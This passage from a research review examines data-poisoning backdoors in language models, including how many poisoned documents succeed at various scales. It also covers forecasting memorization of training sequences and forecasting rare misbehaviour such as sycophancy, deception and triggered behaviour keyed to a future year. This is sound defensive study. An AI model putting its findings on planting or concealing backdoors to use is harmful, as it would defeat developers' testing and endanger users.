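If a and b are about equal, the number of exposures needed stays constant when the model and data grow together, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If only the model grows, fewer exposures are needed, so the same amount of poison should succeed more often, as Hu and colleagues found. If only the data grows, more exposures are needed, which agrees with Hubble.

The results limit this explanation. In the 600-million-parameter model, 100 documents failed with 6 billion tokens and 250 worked with 24 billion, so four times as much data raised the number needed by less than 2.5 times. That puts a below about 0.66. Similar reasoning across the model sizes puts a and b within about 0.3 of each other. Both could be 0.5, in which case a model with 4 billion parameters would need about 2.6 times fewer exposures than one with 0.6 billion trained on the same data. But zero for both would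 fit Souly and colleagues' results just as well, and the fine-tuning results suggest that a is small. The two effects can be reconciled, but the gibberish experiments don't show that either exists.

The best test would vary model size and the amount of clean data separately for the same behavior, with several seeds. The closest test so far is three runs by Hu and colleagues, who gave models of different sizes 50,000 poisoned documents each and a dataset matched to the model's size. Success was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. Neither hypothesis fits, since the rates should be similar if a trigger needs a fixed number of examples and should fall steadily if it needs a fixed share. The 20.8% is especially odd because three runs of the same model with ten times as many poisoned documents, and four times the share, averaged only 4.0%. Luck is the simplest explanation,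 since there was only one run per setting.

Graf and colleagues' results don't fit the formula easily either. If only the number of exposures mattered, 20 times as many should have produced a stronger preference in the largest model, unless the effect had already reached its maximum. The mismatch may be because this preference had no trigger. Ordinary text also discusses the two companies, so clean data directly affects the preference too, and more of it can outweigh the poison.

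The poisoned share also seems to matter for general damage to a model. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that perplexity on clean text rose approximately as a power of the poisoned share. They used larger shares than the backdoor studies and did not measure triggered behavior.

### When a backdoor costs nothing

Clean data hardly ever contains a rare trigger, so a model can learn to respond to it without getting any ordinary example wrong. Manoj and Blum (2021) formalized this idea for binary classifiers in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*.

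They define memorization capacity, which is different from storage in bits. Suppose a learner can choose from a family of classifiers, one of which is always right on ordinary data. The memorization capacity is the largest number k for which there are k separate sets of inputs such that, whatever label we assign to each set, some classifier in the family gives exactly those labels and is still right on ordinary data with probability 1. It measures how many arbitrary extra rules the learner could adopt without losing accuracy.

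For example, suppose each input is a list of 100 numbers, but ordinary inputs vary in only 60 independent directions. A linear classifier's weights for the other 40 directions have no effect on ordinary inputs. They can take any values, so the memorization capacity is at least 40. Now suppose ordinary inputs fill a solid region around the origin, and the boundary between the two labels has to be a flat surface through the origin. Any change to this boundary would mislabel some ordinary inputs, so the memorization capacity is zero.

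Ordinary data can cover the whole input space and still leave a learner with capacity to store exceptions. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the correct label switches 3 times. A learner that can use up to 8 switches has 5 left. Giving a single point its own label takes two switches, so the learner can store at least two exceptions. Ordinary accuracy doesn't change, because a single point has zero probability.

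Manoj and Blum proved that a backdoor is possible in their setting if the memorization capacity is at least 1 for the inputs that a trigger can produce, and impossible if it is zero. When it is possible, the following number of poisoned examples is enough, up to a constant factor:

(V + log(1/δ)) / ε

V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is. The backdoor may fail on a share ε of inputs with the trigger, and δ is the allowed probability that the whole attack fails. The amount of clean data does not appear in the formula, because the learner fits every training example perfectly and so can't treat a few poisoned examples as noise, however many clean ones there are.

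This gives a clear reason why the number of poisoned examples could matter more than their share of the data, but it does not explain Souly and colleagues' result. V usually increases with model size, so the upper limit would too, but the number of poisoned documents they needed stayed about the same as models grew. Language models also don't fit every document in their training data. The theorem shows that a suitable classifier exists and that a perfect learner would find it, but a real model may see each poisoned document once and partly forget it.

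Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, start from the share instead. They solved a single-neuron model to find how strong a trigger has to be as the poisoned share π shrinks. The required strength grows as 1/π^(1/2) if the network's features are fixed, but only as 1/π^(1/4) if the network can learn a feature for the trigger. The poisoned share in Souly and colleagues' largest model was 22 times smaller than in their smallest, so the trigger would have to be 4.7 times as strong in the first case and 2.2 times as strong in the second. Seddik and Seddik describe their theory as consistent with a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, but it still predicts some dependence on the share, and it is unclear what the strength of a trigger would mean for a phrase in a text.

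### Would utility and retention have predicted these results?

None of these studies measured utility or retention, so any answer is an inference from work on other kinds of patterns.

Utility is proportional to frequency, so a model of a given size should need a fixed share of poisoned data. Larger models can learn rarer patterns, so they should need a smaller share. With the exponent of 1.152 from Gu and colleagues' biographies, a 13-billion-parameter model should be able to learn patterns about 35 times rarer than a 600-million-parameter model can. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned share fell by a factor of only 22, so the number of documents needed would fall slightly, for example from 200 to about 125. Both numbers lie between the 100 that failed and the 250 that worked, so a threshold based on invented biographies would have predicted the nearly constant number quite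 well.

The rule may have been right for the wrong reason. For a model of fixed size, it predicts that a trigger needs a fixed share of the data, which the 600-million-parameter runs contradict. The theory behind the rule also assumes that a model has finished training, but these models saw each poisoned document only once.

If retention limits learning, a model of fixed size should need more poisoned documents when more clean data separates them. In the 600-million-parameter runs with 250 poisoned documents, the average gap between those documents grew from 24 million to 96 million tokens with no obvious drop in the attack's success. Perhaps a single exposure to such a simple behavior leaves a trace strong enough to last through either gap. That would fit the behavior's slow decline under continued clean pretraining.

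Models in Hu and colleagues' experiments had little time to forget the backdoor between poisoned documents, because at a share of 0.1%, each batch of about 786,000 tokens contained roughly four of them. Better retention between those documents therefore probably doesn't explain the larger models' success. The larger models may have kept more of the backdoor through the first stage of clean training, or they may have been better at acting on what they had learned. The measurements can't separate these explanations, because a model can't show the behavior reliably before it has learned the agent format. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted preference through clean fine-tuning, so larger models don't always retain more.

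Utility correctly predicts at least the direction of the result in Hu and colleagues' main runs, since a larger model should have a lower threshold at the same share. It could not have predicted the success rates, because nobody has measured how strong each backdoor's features are. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 92.7% with one set of poisoned documents and 3.2% with the other, although the trigger, planted command, amount of poison and clean data were all the same.

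## How well can memorization of a particular sequence be forecast?

A developer who wants to know which strings a model will memorize can train a model on the same data with less compute and see what it memorizes. Biderman and colleagues, who posed the forecasting problem in 2023, tested this with both a smaller model trained on the whole corpus and the target model itself, stopped partway through training.

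### Predicting from a smaller model

The Pythia models suit this test because every size saw the same 146 million sequences in the same order. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, memorized 1.62% of them, or about 2.4 million, counting a sequence as memorized if the model reproduced a 32-token continuation exactly. Biderman and colleagues then used the sequences that each smaller model had memorized to predict which ones the largest would memorize.

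| Parameters of the smaller model | Precision | Recall | Length of its list, relative to the number the 12B model memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 95.6% | 19.7% | 21% |
| 160 million | 94.8% | 28.9% | 30% |
| 410 million | 94.0% | 40.1% | 43% |
| 1.0 billion | 93.1% | 51.2% | 55% |
| 1.4 billion | 92.6% | 55.4% | 60% |
| 2.8 billion | 90.9% | 65.8% | 72% |
| 6.9 billion | 88.4% | 79.5% | 90% |

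The last column follows from the other two, because recall divided by precision gives the length of the list.

The precision is high, given that a list of random sequences would have a precision of 1.62%. The 70-million-parameter model memorized about 490,000 sequences, and the large model memorized all but 21,000 of them. But the large model also memorized 1.9 million sequences that the small one did not. If the small model recites a sensitive passage, the developer can be almost sure that the large model will too. If it doesn't, the developer learns very little, because the chance that the large model will memorize the passage is still about 1.3%, compared with 1.6% for a random sequence. Using the 6.9-billion-parameter model instead only lowers this chance to about 0.3%, even though training it takes more than half as much compute as training the large model.

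### Why precision is high and recall is low

A larger model memorizes nearly everything that a smaller one does, and much more. Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern when they tracked individual sentences across Pythia models of different sizes. Over 90% of the sentences that were highly memorized in a smaller model stayed highly memorized in the larger one. A few dropped to a low score, and the researchers take this as a sign that some memorization is random.

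If the smaller model's list falls almost entirely inside the larger model's, its length limits its recall:

recall = precision × (length of the list / number of sequences the target memorized)

The 70-million-parameter model's list is 21% as long as the target's, so its recall could not exceed 21% even if every entry were correct. It reached 19.7%, so the shortfall comes almost entirely from the list's length rather than from wrong entries. We would expect this if the frequency a pattern needs in order to be memorized falls with model size, as it did for the invented biographies in Gu and colleagues' experiments.

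A longer list would probably have higher recall. For example, a developer could flag the tenth of sequences with the lowest loss under the small model, instead of only those the model recites perfectly. Biderman and colleagues were willing to accept lower precision for higher recall, but listing only perfect recitations gives no way to make that trade. In a stricter test that required 64 matching tokens, recall fell to 14.0% for the smallest model and 77.5% for the 6.9-billion-parameter one.

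The averages probably also overstate how well memorization of rare strings can be forecast. Sequences that Prashanth and colleagues call "recollected", meaning neither common nor regular, made up a much smaller share of what the smallest model memorized than of what the largest model memorized. Given these shares and the lengths of the two lists, the smallest model could have memorized at most about 8% of the largest model's recollected sequences. A leaked medical record would more likely belong to this group than to the heavily copied licenses and website boilerplate that dominate the totals.

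### Checkpoints at equal compute

Biderman and colleagues tested the second method on checkpoints, which are copies of the 12-billion-parameter model saved at even intervals during training. They scored all of the checkpoints on the first 23 million sequences, because the earliest checkpoint had seen no others. Recall rose from 50.0% at the first checkpoint to 91.6% at the last one before the end of training, while precision stayed between 91% and 94%.

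The first figure means that the model had already been trained on all of these sequences but could reproduce only half of those it would eventually memorize. It may have finished memorizing the rest from later copies or near-copies, or it may have needed to store less of each sequence as it got better at predicting ordinary language. Some may also have been stored in the parameters without appearing in the output, like the hidden sequences that Duan, Khona and colleagues recovered by adding noise.

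By the rule that compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two methods compare as follows:

| Trial run | Share of the full run's compute | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 billion parameters, complete | 8% | 51.2% |
| 1.4 billion parameters, complete | 12% | 55.4% |
| 12 billion parameters, 23 million sequences | 16% | 50.0% |
| 2.8 billion parameters, complete | 23% | 65.8% |
| 12 billion parameters, 44 million sequences | 30% | 57.5% |
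| 12 billion parameters, 65 million sequences | 45% | 64.1% |
| 6.9 billion parameters, complete | 58% | 79.5% |
| 12 billion parameters, 85 million sequences | 58% | 71.1% |
| 12 billion parameters, 105 million sequences | 72% | 80.9% |
| 12 billion parameters, 126 million sequences | 86% | 91.6% |

The smaller models did better for the same compute. The complete 1.0-billion-parameter run used about half the compute of the first checkpoint and had slightly higher recall. The comparison is not exact, because the checkpoint figures cover only the first 23 million sequences.

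Biderman and colleagues also included partly trained small models in their comparison, and found that the best predictor depended on the compute budget. With less than about 1% of the full run's compute, larger models gave better forecasts than smaller ones. Between about 1% and 10%, model size made no difference. From about 10%, the smallest model that could use the whole budget gave the best forecasts.

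In their 2026 position paper, however, Biderman and colleagues write that the 2023 work found that intermediate checkpoints predict final memorization better than smaller, fully trained models do. That is true of the latest checkpoints if we ignore compute, and perhaps at very small compute budgets. Otherwise, the smaller models predicted better in the 2023 results. An early draft of the 2023 paper reported much higher recall for checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. The later claim may come from that draft, but this is a guess.

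A checkpoint requires no extra training if the developer finishes the run, whereas a smaller model is an added expense unless the developer has another use for it. But a checkpoint can only show what the model has memorized from the data it has seen so far. If the sequences that the 12-billion-parameter model memorized are spread evenly through the corpus, the first checkpoint would have revealed only about 8% of them.

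Biderman and colleagues therefore recommended moving sensitive sequences to the start of the data, assuming that a sequence's position doesn't affect whether it is memorized. But the Hubble models forgot texts that appeared only early in training, so the move would probably change the outcome being forecast, making the fully trained model less likely to retain the sequences. More of the early warnings would also be false, because the model would later forget some of the sequences that triggered them.

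### Replications and later predictors

The results also held for a second set of Pythia models trained on data without duplicates, where recall ranged from 21.8% for the smallest model to 80.7% for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. The position paper also cites *LLM360* (2023) as a replication. That project released the training data and checkpoints of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model, and found that the sequences memorized by different checkpoints were strongly correlated.

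A strong correlation doesn't guarantee high recall. When memorization is rare, the correlation between two models' lists of memorized sequences is roughly the square root of precision times recall, so the first Pythia checkpoint would have a correlation of about 0.68 with the finished model despite missing half of the sequences that the finished model memorized. Amber's checkpoints memorized the most recent data much better than earlier data. The memorization score for each part of the corpus then dropped a little and later rose again, so a forecast may depend on how long before the checkpoint a passage appeared.

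Chen and colleagues compared how common each token was in the training data before and after the point where the prompt ends and the model has to continue. The first token of the continuation was on average slightly more common than the last token of the prompt in sequences that the 1-billion-parameter model had memorized, but much less common in sequences that it had not memorized at all. This fits what Prashanth and colleagues found for rare sequences.

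A developer could measure this before training. Chen and colleagues also trained a separate network to predict, token by token, which parts of a continuation a Pythia model would reproduce. Its predictions were better for larger models, but worse for memorized text, which a developer needs to catch, than for text the model had not memorized. The network also learned from the outputs of finished models, which a developer doesn't have before training.

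Eichin and colleagues built the most accurate early predictor. They took 128 sequences, half of which the finished model had memorized, and fitted a linear classifier to measurements from a single checkpoint. One measurement was the model's loss on the sequence. The others came from their simulated training updates, such as how closely the updates aligned with what would help the model learn the sequence. They tested the classifier on sequences they hadn't used to fit it.

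For the 1-billion-parameter model, 7% of the way through training, the classifier was right 90.6% of the time using all the measurements. Its accuracy was 84.4% with loss alone and 75.0% with the other measurements alone. Accuracy peaked at 96.1% about 28% of the way through training. Loss was less informative in larger models, which also predict unmemorized text well. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, early accuracy was 77.3% with loss alone and 88.3% with all the measurements.

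These figures are for a sample in which half the sequences were memorized. The 1-billion-parameter model memorized only about 0.9% of the whole corpus. Suppose a developer applies the classifier to 1,000 sequences from that corpus, and it misclassifies 9.4% of those the model will memorize and 9.4% of those it won't. It would flag about 8 of the 9 sequences that the model will memorize, along with 93 that it won't. Precision would be only 8%, but recall would be about 91%. That is much closer to what Biderman and colleagues wanted than a short list with few mistakes would be.

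Eichin and colleagues' classifier can't yet provide a usable forecast. For each model size, they fitted it using sequences that they already knew the finished model of that size had or hadn't memorized. A developer would have to fit it on an earlier model and hope that it transfers to the new one. The sample was also small and left out code and repetitive text. The researchers describe the classifier as a check on their explanation of memorization, and say that computing the measurements it uses would be infeasible for a whole dataset. A developer with a short list of sensitive passages would only need to compute them for those passages, though.

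They also found that between 10% and 20% of the sequences they sampled from the 2023 list of memorized sequences failed the same test when they repeated it. Usually only a few tokens differed, and they suspect small numerical differences between computers are the cause. Part of the error in any forecast of exact recitation may therefore have nothing to do with training.

In the position paper, Biderman and colleagues conclude that the core of the original problem is still open, despite the replication and several related studies. The problem is to predict, given a dataset in a fixed order, which sequences a large model will memorize, without training that model. Eichin and colleagues' paper came out later that year, but it covers too few sequences to change this conclusion.

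### Estimating the effect of one example

All of these methods look for signs that a model is memorizing a sequence. *Data attribution* estimates how a model would change if its training data were different, for example if one document were missing. The effect of removing a document on the model's performance on that same document is called counterfactual memorization, which Morris and colleagues treat as a special case of their measure. Feldman and Zhang's memorization score for images works the same way, but computing it took thousands of training runs. Attribution methods try to estimate such effects without retraining.

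The usual approach gives each training example i a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the example counts normally and 0 if it is absent. The model's loss f on some test passage then depends on all of the weights. The influence of an example is the rate at which f changes as its weight changes, and the estimate for a different dataset is:

estimated loss = current loss + Σ influenceᵢ × (wᵢ − 1)

If the current loss is 0.2 and an example has an influence of −1.5, removing the example should raise the loss to 1.7. This estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly as the example's weight goes from 1 to 0, so it can be wrong when removing the example has a large effect.

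Randomness sets another limit. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, divide the expected squared error of an attribution method into two parts:

error = (estimate − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome between runs

A better method can reduce only the first part. The second comes from the random seed, so no analysis of the data can remove it. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid it by fixing the initialization and the order of the data, and asking instead how that particular run would have turned out with some examples missing.

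MAGIC computes the exact influence by working backward through every step of training. To test it, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of examples, retrained, and scored how well MAGIC had predicted the ranking of the resulting losses, with 1 meaning a perfect ranking and 0 no better than chance. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on a small image classifier and 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned. Earlier methods scored 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma. MAGIC's score fell when they removed more of the data, such as 20%.

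The method takes three to five times as much compute as the training run for each test passage, so a developer with 1,000 sensitive passages would need as much compute as 3,000 to 5,000 runs. The language experiments involved fine-tuning, not pretraining. They also tested predictions of loss on separate test passages, so they don't show how well the method would predict the effect of removing a memorized passage from the training data on the model's ability to recite it. The method also requires a completed run, so to use it as a forecast, a developer would have to apply it to a small model and assume that the large one will respond to the data in the same way.

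Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested that assumption. They trained models of several sizes on ten different datasets and checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss on a test also did so for a model with 760 million parameters. The losses of models with 57 million parameters, which took 175 times less compute, were generally highly correlated with the large model's losses, even on some tests where the small models' answers were no better than guesses. The losses of the smallest models, with 40 million parameters, predicted the large model's losses poorly on two of the six test sets, both made up of questions and answers.

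Agreement on individual test items was less consistent. The small and large models responded similarly on the great majority of items in HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, but agreed less on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. Khaddaj and colleagues also computed influences on small image classifiers and used them to predict the losses of a much larger one. On ImageNet, using classifiers 1,000 times smaller lowered the ranking score only from 0.21 to 0.19, so the small models were nearly as good as the large one for this purpose, although even 0.21 is a low score.

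The high correlations are compatible with the low recall of small Pythia models because they describe different things. Khaddaj and colleagues replaced whole datasets and compared losses, while the Pythia forecasts concern single sequences and a strict threshold. Adding a passage to the training data could lower the loss on it in both a small and a large model, yet only the large model's loss might fall far enough for the model to recite it. Small models may therefore be more useful for identifying which sources of data matter than for identifying which strings a large model will be able to repeat.

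A developer with a good influence estimate may still not know what to remove. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used influence scores to find the documents behind a small model's toxic output. Dropping the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores had not separated toxic passages from common function words or from stray toxic words in harmless documents. Penalizing specific groups of tokens instead reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. The paper also notes that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the data mixture are different interventions, so an estimate for one may not hold for another.

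### How many sequences, and which ones?

The Pythia results allow a much better forecast of how many sequences the largest model memorizes than of which ones. Between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, each doubling in size added about 10 percentage points to the relative list length in the first table. Extending that trend to 12 billion parameters gives 93% of the number of sequences that the 12-billion-parameter model actually memorized. The 2.8-billion-parameter model, the largest used in this estimate, missed 34% of those sequences. This is only one example, calculated after the results were known.

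Errors about individual passages can cancel out in a total. Suppose each of a million passages has an independent 1% chance of being memorized, depending on the seed. The number memorized will almost certainly be between 9,700 and 10,300. But no list of predicted passages can be expected to have a precision above 1%, because nothing distinguishes in advance the ones the model will memorize.

Researchers can also correct a total for passages that a model completes by ordinary prediction. Cooper and colleagues define a calibrated memorization rate as the share of training passages that a model completes minus the share for similar unseen passages. With 10-token endings and a very low bar for what counts as a completion, the model completed over 50% of the training passages, but also over 30% of the unseen ones. This subtraction doesn't reveal which of the completed training passages the model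 would have completed without training on them. Cooper and colleagues also note that researchers in this field usually consider it worse to overstate memorization than to understate it. For a developer screening sensitive data, understating it is worse.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, use the same distinction between totals and items to correct benchmark scores. A model that saw some test questions in training will score too high. They propose that developers deliberately insert a few test questions a known number of times, which they call spiking, and use these to learn how a model's loss relates to the probability that a question was in its training data:

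probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × s + b)))

Here s is a score based on the model's predictions for the question, and a and b are constants fitted to the inserted questions. With only two constants to fit, about ten inserted examples were enough. A version fitted to Wikipedia passages also worked well on test questions.

They tested this on the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens, using three benchmarks. The table shows how often the model had a lower loss on a randomly chosen inserted question than on a randomly chosen question it had not seen. Guessing would give 50%.

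| Copies in the training data | Correct ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53–55% |
| 16 | 69–72% |
| 64 or 256 | 99.5–100% |

For questions that appeared once in training, even a comparison with a twin model that had never seen them gave only 53% to 56%. An item-level test therefore works almost perfectly for heavily repeated questions but barely works for those that appeared once, even though it is run after training and involves no forecasting.

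The correction to the total score is more forgiving. Each question's score becomes a weighted average of the model's actual result and an estimate, based partly on a second model, of how the model would have done without seeing the question. The weight on the estimate is the probability that the question was in the training data. For example, if that probability is 0.9, a question the model answered correctly, but would have had an estimated 0.4 chance of answering correctly without seeing it, counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46.

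In simulated tests with 500 MMLU questions, 30% of them contaminated, the uncorrected score was typically off by 13.1 percentage points when the contaminated questions had 64 or 256 copies. The correction reduced this error to 1.8 points. When they had one copy each, the correction raised the error from 1.8 points to 2.3. The correction did worse when the contaminated questions were the hard ones, reducing the error from 29.2 points to 15.4.

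Inserted items are a reliable guide only if the model learns them in the same way as the data they stand for, which isn't guaranteed. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) fine-tuned models on invented records that each contained a known secret. When the secret was part of the input during training, a model could learn to copy it from there but fail to recall it once it was removed, even after many repetitions. When the model had to predict the secret from the surrounding text, it could learn to recall it reliably.

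Measured memorization also changed substantially with when a record appeared and which other records were inserted with it, even though the number of repetitions stayed the same. A developer who inserts ten test passages near the end of training could therefore get a misleading estimate for a patient record that appeared near the beginning. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend checking whether results hold under different presentation, timing and companion records before applying them to other data.

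## Can anyone forecast which rare dangerous behaviors a model will learn?

A developer can list the passages that a model must not recite, but a dangerous behavior may be one that nobody has thought of. The developer's ability to forecast depends on what is already known. In one situation, the developer knows the pattern and wants to predict whether the model will learn it. In another, the developer has the training data but doesn't know what behavior it will produce. In a third, training is over, and the model may have a behavior too rare to show up in tests. Researchers have developed separate methods for these situations, and success in one doesn't imply success in the others.

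### When the developer knows the pattern

Suppose a developer suspects that an attacker has planted documents linking a trigger to a harmful behavior. The developer could invent a harmless stand-in, such as a made-up phrase that switches the model to German, and insert it into a smaller training run as often as the suspected documents appear in the real corpus. The developer would then repeat the run with the same seed but without the stand-in. If only the first model switched to German, the developer would know that this many documents can plant this kind of link in a model of that size.

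A small trial can include as many stand-in documents as there are dangerous documents in the full training run, or it can include them at the same share of the data, and the choice can decide the result. For example, Souly and colleagues' largest model learned a backdoor from 250 documents. A trial with 600 million parameters and 12 billion tokens would take about 0.2% of the compute, but at the same share of the data it would contain only about 12 stand-in documents. Even 100 documents failed in their experiments, so this trial would almost certainly have missed the backdoor. With 250 documents, it would have correctly predicted it.

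Matching the number is therefore safer, but it can still miss a backdoor that only larger models learn well, like the one in Hu and colleagues' main runs. A developer would need trials at several sizes, with several seeds at each. Ten trials that each used 0.2% of the full run's compute would use only 2% in total, but they would measure how much small models vary, and the large model may vary by a different amount.

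The surrounding data is harder to imitate. Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor appeared only when the training set also contained matching clean examples, so a trial would need a realistic sample of the data most similar to the stand-in. The stand-in may also differ from the real attack in ways that affect whether the model learns the behavior. Hu and colleagues' two sets of poisoned documents had very different success rates even though they used the same trigger and command, and a harmless stand-in would probably resemble the real documents less than those two sets resembled each other. If the model learns the behavior in a trial, that is a good reason to remove the documents, but a negative result is only weak evidence that they are safe.

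For verbatim strings, the developer can skip the stand-in and check which of the real sequences a smaller model memorizes. The difficulty then is low recall. The Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters had a recall of 0.554 as a predictor of what the largest model would memorize. If the large model will memorize ten dangerous sequences, and the predictor catches each one independently, the chance of catching all ten is:

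0.554¹⁰ ≈ 0.003, or about 0.3%

The same calculation for other levels of recall shows how good a predictor would have to be. The second and third rows use the recall of the 6.9-billion-parameter model and of the last checkpoint before the end of training, and the fourth is hypothetical:

| Recall | Chance of catching all ten | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 55.4% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
| 79.5% | 10% | 2.1 |
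| 91.6% | 42% | 0.8 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Independence is a strong assumption, because a predictor tends to catch or miss similar sequences together. If the ten sequences were near-copies of one document, the chance of catching them all could be as high as 55.4%, but the chance of missing them all would rise from 0.03% to 44.6%.

### When the data are known but the behavior is not

Reading training data doesn't reliably show what a model will learn from it. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Several groups have therefore tried to predict the change in behavior from the data's effect on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally.

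One such method, from 2025, uses persona vectors. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an automated procedure takes a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and collects activations from two contrasting groups of responses. The difference between the groups' average activations is the persona vector, a direction in the model's internal representation corresponding to the trait. The developer then measures how far each training example's activations differ from the base model's along this direction. A large difference marks an example as likely to push the model toward the trait. The method can flag examples that ordinary content filters miss.

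Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, used a similar idea to predict the effect of a whole dataset. They ran the untrained model on the examples and averaged its activations at the last token of each one. They then added this average, h, to the model's activations a while it answered test questions:

new activations = a + α × h

The constant α sets the strength of the push. If the model now names pandas more often as its favorite animal, the forecast is that training on the data will have the same effect. The datasets contained no open reference to their targets, and neither a keyword search nor a language model acting as a judge found anything in them. For Qwen3-14B, the shares of answers naming the target were:

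| Target of the hidden bias | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are close. The third gets the direction right, but a developer relying on it would have expected a mild preference instead of a near-total one. The fourth gets the direction wrong. However, training on ordinary data lowered the rate even further, to 0.8%, so the method may have detected a real upward effect that was hidden by a larger downward effect of training in general.

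Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a developer making a real forecast wouldn't know which value was best. The forecasts took much less compute than training, about 450 seconds on one processor compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for Qwen3-14B.

Averaging is the main weakness for rare patterns. Every example in these datasets carried the bias, and Wang and colleagues left mixtures with normal data for later work. If only one example in 1,000 carried the bias, it would contribute a thousandth of the average, and the other 999 would probably obscure its effect.

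### A benchmark for forecasts

The largest test of such forecasts so far is a benchmark from Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and sycophancy. The benchmark has more than 5,000 forecasting questions, each about whether training a given model on a given dataset significantly increased a given misbehavior. To imitate a developer with a new model, they tested the forecasts on the five most capable models and on datasets that they hadn't used to build the forecaster.

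Leading language models forecast poorly when asked directly. Given one case in which the misbehavior increased and one in which it didn't, the best model ranked the first higher about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models forecasting their own behavior scored below 50%. Chen, Lee and colleagues did better by having a language model inspect each dataset and rate how coherently it pushed toward the particular misbehavior and how broadly it pushed toward misbehavior in general. A simple statistical model combined these ratings with how often that misbehavior had increased in earlier runs and how often the target model already showed it. This forecaster ranked 80% of pairs correctly.

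The forecaster's yes-or-no predictions were right 69.7% of the time on a test set balanced between the two outcomes. In the full test set, only about 22% of cases showed an increase. If the forecaster is equally accurate on both kinds of case, then out of 1,000 cases it would catch 153 of the 220 increases and raise 236 false alarms. This recall of 70% and precision of 39% might be good enough for choosing which datasets to examine more closely, but not for deciding which are safe.

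The benchmark doesn't test rare patterns either. Each dataset had 1,000 examples, and when Chen, Lee and colleagues mixed bad examples into real training data, the bad examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of the dataset. The inspecting model read about 100 to 200 examples. A random sample of 200 would include a one-in-a-million example only 0.02% of the time, although the inspecting model could also search the data.

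They also used the forecaster's ratings to decide which examples to remove from a real dataset of ordinary conversations. On the multiple-choice questions, models trained on the remaining examples usually showed less misbehavior. In long simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

### From one topic to another

A developer who has seen a trait in one setting may want to know how far it will spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on examples of a trait within one topic, such as unsafe medical advice, and measured it in others, such as home repairs. The two rates followed an approximately straight line after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

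Φ⁻¹(rate in the new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training topic)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. If α were −0.8 and β were 0.7, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to about 21% of home repair questions. A model that gives unsafe answers to 90% of medical questions would give them to about 54% of home repair questions.

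Mukherjee and colleagues tested the line as a forecast by fitting it to all the models but one and predicting the rates for the one left out. In the median case, the line explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe advice. One model's unsafe behavior spread from extreme sports to medicine with a slope of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the others. The forecast also requires the trained model's rate in the original topic, so a developer can make it only after some training.

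All of these methods need a named trait to look for and ordinary prompts that reveal it. A backdoor that activates only on a trigger could go undetected on every such prompt, and the trigger for an inductive backdoor, like the one activated by the year 1984, might not appear in the data.

### When the model has learned a behavior too rare to see

After training, a developer can test the model directly, but a million clean tests don't rule out a failure that occurs once in ten million uses. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied how to estimate such small probabilities without waiting for the event to occur, a problem they call low-probability estimation.

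*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) motivates this kind of estimation with the example of a model that checks every input for signs that the year is 2032 and behaves well until then. Testers would have to write documents realistic enough to pass that check, and one wrong detail, such as an implausible president, could make a document fail. With a good estimator, they could randomize the details they were unsure of. The estimator would only have to detect that some combination triggers the bad behavior, without anyone finding that combination.

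Wu and Hilton's experiments were much simpler, using language models with one, two and four layers and inputs of randomly drawn tokens, such as a string of Spanish words. The "catastrophe" was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next. The researchers chose tokens that ranked first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs, and found the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times. The estimators could use only about 65,000 runs, which would give ordinary sampling about a 6% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event at least once.

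One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change:

probability = average over the new inputs of [p(x) / q(x) if the event occurs, otherwise 0]

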